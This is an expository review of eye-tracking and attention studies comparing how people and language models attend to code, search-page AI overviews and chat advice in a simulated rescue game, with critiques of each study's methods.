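Most experiments so far showed people images. Many reviewers read text, and Albarazi, Zakharov and colleagues (2026) note in *GAZEAIDE* that software developers increasingly review AI-generated code. Some findings from images have counterparts in code. People can look straight at a bug and miss it, and how well a model's map matches human attention depends heavily on how researchers make the map. But the newest eye-tracking studies, of code review, search pages and simulated rescue missions, measured how much attention people gave to AI content, which isn't the same as reviewing it. They didn't compare people's gaze on correct and incorrect AI outputs.

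### How reading differs from looking at an image

People can scan an X-ray in any order, but they usually read code from top to bottom. In *Same Scrutiny, More Time* (Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues, 2026), most of the 32 software practitioners said they did this, leaving that order mainly to follow a call to another function. A simple rule that the next fixation will land near the last one therefore predicts a good deal of where people look in code. Researchers have to correct for this habit, as they do for centre bias in images.

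The evidence a reviewer needs may also be off the screen. A radiologist can see the whole film at once, but whether code is right may depend on another file. Wallace, Bansal and colleagues (2025) point out in *Programmer Visual Attention During Context-Aware Code Summarization* that most studies of programmers' attention covered only one function or method at a time. According to Khojah's team, Bertram and colleagues found that reviewers shifted their gaze from the code to its tests when they believed a patch was machine-generated. An eye tracker that covered only the code would have recorded a drop in attention, although reading the tests can be a sensible way to check a patch.

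Code reviewers also look at information about the author. It Will Never Work in Theory's *Beyond the Code Itself* (2021) describes an eye-tracking study by Ford and colleagues in which programmers evaluated proposed code changes. After the code, they looked most at technical signals such as the contributor's previous work. They also looked at social signals more than they remembered.

The biggest difference is that an explanation map may not mark what the reviewer examines. A radiologist examines the same X-ray that the model was given, so the map covers the evidence. When a model writes code, its input is a request in ordinary language, and the reviewer mostly examines the output. A map of the input highlights words in the request, which may show that the model ignored a condition, but it can't mark the faulty line of code.

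Text can also be explained with citations or written reasons. A citation points to a source that should support a statement, even if the model didn't use that source to write it. It can therefore be useful evidence without being a faithful explanation, but a reviewer has to open the source to benefit from it.

### Uncovering blurred code with a mouse

Many comparisons between programmers and models use the model's attention weights instead of the explanation methods described for images. As a language model processes each token (a word or piece of a word), it computes weights that determine how much information to take from each earlier token. These weights are easy to record, but a token with a large weight doesn't necessarily have much influence on the output. Attention weights sometimes disagree with other explanation methods, and researchers still dispute how far to trust them as explanations.

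*Thinking Like a Developer?* (Paltenghi and Pradel, 2021) compared the attention weights of two neural networks with the attention of 91 people. The people and the networks all had to name Java methods, which are blocks of code that each do one job. The researchers measured people's attention without an eye tracker, by blurring the code and having participants uncover a few tokens at a time with the mouse or cursor. In a 2023 talk about the study, also called *Thinking Like a Developer?*, Pradel gives the rank correlations between the people's attention and the networks'. A rank correlation compares the order of the tokens by attention, not the weights themselves.

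| Network and type of attention | All methods | Methods it named fairly accurately |
|---|---|---|
| Convolutional network, regular attention | 0.08 | 0.24 |
| Convolutional network, copy attention | 0.49 | 0.55 |
| Transformer, regular attention | −0.20 | 0.02 |
| Transformer, copy attention | 0.47 | 0.55 |

Copy attention selects words in the code to reuse in the name. A person naming the method probably looks for the same words, which would explain the better match. But both types of attention come from the same network, so someone who examined only the regular attention would conclude that the network and the people used different evidence.

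Pradel interprets the last column as a sign that more human-like predictions are more accurate, and recommends using human attention in training. That may be right, but some methods are also easier to name. If a method contains the words that belong in its name, the network is more likely to name it correctly, and people and networks are more likely to pick out the same words.

The researchers also studied bug fixing, which is closer to correcting an AI output. Across 16 bugs, 27 developers succeeded in 69.4% of 98 attempts, while only 2.5% of the top five suggestions from each of two repair networks worked. *Where to Look When Repairing Code?* (2023) found that the developers focused heavily on operators, the symbols for actions such as adding or comparing, while neither network gave them much attention. Networks that rarely fixed a bug would probably differ from people who usually did,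 so this result is weak evidence about more capable models.

Uncovering tokens is more deliberate than looking and resembles the outlining task in Müller's experiment with photographs. The blur hides the layout of the code, and the interface probably misses quick glances because a mouse moves more slowly than the eyes. *Where to Look When Repairing Code?* offers evidence that its interface captures attention accurately, but Paltenghi and others later switched to eye tracking because they feared the blur changed how people explored code.

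### Following the eyes through a program

*Follow-up Attention* (Paltenghi, Pandita and colleagues, 2022) tracked the gaze of 25 developers as they answered questions about code, in 92 usable sessions. One question asked what could happen if a program for classifying triangles didn't sort its inputs. Three language models answered the same questions. The rank correlation between the developers' gaze and each model's attention was 0.22 for CodeGen, 0.20 for InCoder and 0.04 for GPT-J, which was trained mainly on ordinary text.

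These gaze maps are coarse. The researchers assigned each fixation to an area three lines high and nine characters wide, partly to allow for eye-tracker error. The data can therefore show which few lines someone read, but not whether they noticed a particular operator in one of those lines.

Paltenghi and colleagues also tried to predict where a developer would look next. They measured the connection from token $i$ to token $j$ by finding every fixation on $i$ that came before a fixation on $j$ and adding up

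$$S_{i,j} = \sum \int_{t_j}^{t_j+d_j} e^{-\alpha\,(t-(t_i+d_i))}\,dt$$

where $t_i$ and $d_i$ are the start and duration of the fixation on $i$, and likewise for $j$. The connection is strong when a long look at $j$ comes soon after a look at $i$. They set $\alpha$ to 0.1. If time is in seconds, a one-second look at $j$ immediately after $i$ adds 0.95, and the same look ten seconds later adds only 0.35. The researchers then adjusted the scores for people's tendency to look near where they were already looking.

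Their best predictor, follow-up attention, uses consecutive layers of the CodeGen model. It links two tokens strongly if the tokens that attend to one in one layer also attend to the other in the next layer. The researchers listed the three most likely next lines according to the model and according to a developer's gaze, and the two lists overlapped by 47% on average. The developer's list overlapped by only 42.3% with a list from another developer's session.

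The 47% is equal to sharing about 1.4 of the three lines, which is a looser measure than the next-line accuracy the abstract describes. The comparison also favors the model, because one developer's session, like one viewer's gaze on a photograph, is a noisy guide to what another will do. The order reverses under rank correlation, which is 0.56 between developers and 0.49 between the model and a developer.

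Even the attention weights from CodeGen's first layer, adjusted to work in both directions, matched the 42.3% overlap between developers. The first layer does very little processing, so part of the agreement may come from simple similarities between tokens, such as a repeated variable name. A person tracing that variable would look at the same places, so the model could agree with them without understanding the program as they do.

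### Highlighting words in the request

Kou, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Do Large Language Models Pay Similar Attention Like Human Programmers When Generating Code?*, compared the words that programmers considered important in 1,138 short programming tasks with the words that most influenced six language models. Two programmers marked the words, and a third checked some of their choices. The study did not record gaze or mouse activity.

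One of their methods, BERT masking, is similar to occlusion. It replaces a word in the request with another plausible word, has the model write the code again, and scores how much the code changed. Another, SHAP, deletes words in many combinations to estimate each word's contribution to the output. The table shows agreement between the programmers' words and each model's top five words, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

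| Model | Tasks solved | Agreement by BERT masking | Agreement by SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 67% | 0.04 | 0.12 |
| CodeGen | 24% | 0.29 | 0.10 |
| InCoder | 15% | 0.25 | 0.11 |
| GPT-J | 12% | 0.26 | 0.10 |
| PolyCoder | 6% | 0.26 | 0.12 |
| CodeParrot | 4% | 0.29 | 0.10 |

GPT-4 agrees least with the programmers when agreement is measured by masking, even though it solves by far the most tasks. Kou and colleagues suggest that very large models may reason differently from people. But GPT-4 agrees with the programmers as well as any other model does when SHAP is used, so the masking method may be responsible for the low agreement. Masking hides a word in the request and compares the wording of the code written before and after. If a capable model writes the same program in a different way after a harmless word is hidden, that word will look important.

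In the study, the attention weights of CodeParrot agreed most with people (0.48), but CodeParrot solved the fewest tasks. Agreement with people is therefore a poor sign that a model's output is correct, at least when comparing models.

Kou and colleagues also examined 211 wrong solutions and concluded that the maps could explain 57 of them. In 32 of these, the model had given little weight to something important. For example, one request was to match an "a" followed by zero or more "b"s, but the code wrongly required at least one "b". The map didn't highlight the phrase "followed by zero or more", so a reviewer who noticed this would know to check how the code handled that phrase.

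In the other 25, the map highlighted the right word but the code was still wrong. When one request asked for a Bell number, a type of number used in counting, the map highlighted "bell" but the code calculated something else. That map would look sensible to a reviewer, as would a heatmap over a blood vessel that an AI has mistaken for a nodule.

Even the 32 gaps may be less useful than they seem. CodeGen's top five words, as measured by masking, included only 43% of the words that the programmers had marked, so gaps must be common in general. Kou and colleagues analysed only wrong solutions, but a reviewer would also need to know how often such gaps appear when the code is right.

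Twenty-two students then rated highlighted requests alongside code from CodeGen. They preferred SHAP, rating it 5.13 out of 7 for matching their attention, compared with 4.59 for a gradient method. Yet in the main comparison, the gradient method's top ten words agreed better with the programmers' choices (0.31, against 0.17 for SHAP). The students saw only eight tasks, which may partly explain the discrepancy, but the discrepancy is still a reason not to treat people's ratings of a map as a measurement of their attention. The researchers didn't test whether highlighting helped the students find mistakes. Highlighting the parts of the code most likely to be wrong would be closer to soft highlighting on images, and probably more useful to a reviewer than highlighting the request.

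### Code that reviewers think an AI wrote

Khojah and colleagues tested how reviewers' gaze changes when they believe an AI wrote the code. Practitioners reviewed four Python files averaging 77 lines each. The researchers labelled some passages as written by a fictional AI tool, although people had written all of the code. Some participants saw a passage with the label and others saw the same passage without it, so differences in the code can't explain the results.

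People spent longer looking at labelled code, especially where it was complex. They looked at one six-line passage for about five seconds longer, an increase of a third, and at a 25-line passage for about 15 seconds longer, an increase of 60%. Their saccades barely changed in length. The researchers treat short saccades as a sign of thorough reading, so they conclude that people read for longer but no more thoroughly.

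That conclusion goes a little too far, because someone who reads a passage twice in the same way spends longer on it without changing the length of their saccades, and they may find the bug on the second reading. In *Human Attention During Localization* (2025), people searched for bugs in C programs. Even those who failed had fixated the faulty line, but those who succeeded went back to it or spent more time on it. They may have gone back because they already suspected something, but revisits to a line still seem a better measure of checking than saccade length.

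The AI label also came with highlighting, a time stamp and the supposed request to the AI, and the unlabelled code had none of these. The highlighting could therefore have drawn some of the extra looking. Showing people a highlighted passage labelled with a human author would help separate this effect from that of believing an AI wrote the code.

Fourteen participants said they used the request itself, some to understand what the code was for and others as a requirement to check the code against. Those who used it as a requirement looked back and forth between the request and the code, as one would expect from action-directed fixations. Khojah's team also describes a study by Tang and colleagues in which developers who knew that code was AI-generated searched more and looked back and forth more often between the code and its comments.

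Twenty of the 32 reviewers said they reviewed labelled and unlabelled code in the same way, but their gaze tended to show some extra attention to the labelled passages. Others changed what they looked for. Those who trusted AI more expected it to get the logic right and concentrated on style, while those who trusted it less checked the logic. Two reviewers could therefore look at a line for the same length of time but check different things.

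Khojah and colleagues planted faults in the files but didn't measure whether people found them, so it's unclear whether the extra time improved the reviews or just slowed them down.

The same gap affects tools that use gaze to support reviewers. Albarazi and colleagues built GAZEAIDE, a prototype that uses a webcam to estimate which code a developer has viewed and for how long. It could remind someone of a function they had skipped, which would help with search errors. But a display that marks code as viewed might reassure a reviewer who looked at a bug and missed it. Webcam gaze estimates can also be off by several lines of ordinary text.

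### AI answers on search pages

People searching the web have to decide whether to rely on an AI output, although they are not formally reviewing it. In Allawati, McKay and colleagues' *An Eye Tracking Study* (2026), 36 people did ten search tasks on copies of Google pages, each with an AI-written overview above the ordinary ranked results. They spent an average of 27.3 seconds looking at the overview and 14.8 seconds at the ranked results, though the results contained 2.8 times as many words.

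The position of the overview probably accounts for some of this, because people tend to look most at the top left of a search page. Allawati and colleagues compared their figures with those from an earlier study by Wu and colleagues:

| What was at the top of the page | Share of looking time on the answer or overview | Share on the first ranked result |
|---|---|---|
| Ranked results only | none shown | 31% |
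| One direct answer | 50% | 20% |
| AI overview | 59% | 9% |

The studies used different people and pages, so the figures don't isolate the effect of AI. An older study found that advertisements at the top received less attention than the first ranked result, which suggests that interest matters as well as position. Researchers could separate these effects by putting the same overview further down the page, or by putting the same text at the top without calling it AI-generated.

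People also divided their time differently depending on the type of task. When they needed to look up a fact, they spent 32.9 seconds on the overview and 13.5 on the ranked results. When they needed to understand a topic, they spent 25.9 and 18.5 seconds, a difference that could be due to chance. The tasks were not evenly divided between the two types, so this comparison is only suggestive.

Eight people mentioned a need to check AI summaries, and some said they used the ranked results to do so. Time spent on the results isn't enough to confirm this, because someone who finds the overview unhelpful would also read them. A better sign of checking would be someone moving from a claim in the overview to the source passage that supports or contradicts it.

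Google's overviews normally link to sources, but the researchers removed the links because of difficulties with the eye-tracking set-up. The study therefore provides no evidence about whether people follow citations. Opening a cited page wouldn't show that someone had checked the claim, since they might never reach the relevant sentence.

### Guidance during a simulated rescue

In *LLM-Mediated Human-AI Interaction in Search and Rescue*, Oveisi and Manjunatha (2026) studied advice about what to do next. Thirteen people played a grid-based game in which they had to find victims, avoid fires and unlock doors. They played once without AI and twice with a language model that gave directions in a chat window when asked. Each request also revealed the victims' health for five seconds, which they could not see when playing without the AI.

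With the AI, players earned more points and rescued more victims per step, but they didn't rescue significantly more victims in total. The extra health information may explain some of the benefit. Players looked less at the game and more at the chat, partly because the chat had advice to read only when the AI was available.

The shift was smaller for the players Oveisi and Manjunatha call experts. The reported effects are probably shares of looking time. If so, the share spent on the game fell by about 18 percentage points for novices and 7 for experts. The researchers say the experts maintained a "verification loop", checking the AI's guidance against the game.

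"Expert" here means someone in the better-performing group on two tests of visual attention, not someone with rescue experience. With only 13 people split into two groups, a few individuals could strongly influence the results. Players also have to look at the game to move around it, even if they follow every instruction without question. The experiment didn't include incorrect advice, so it can't show whether the experts' extra looking would protect them from automation bias.

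Players in this game carried out the AI's suggestions themselves. Someone supervising an AI agent, a system that takes actions on its own, may have to approve a command before it runs, with only a short written reason on the screen. The evidence that the command is safe may be in a file or message they haven't opened. None of the studies described here recorded gaze during such approvals. They also didn't highlight the wrong words or lines on purpose, the way the chocolate factory experiments misplaced boxes, so they can't show whether a misleading highlight would make a reviewer miss an error elsewhere in the text.
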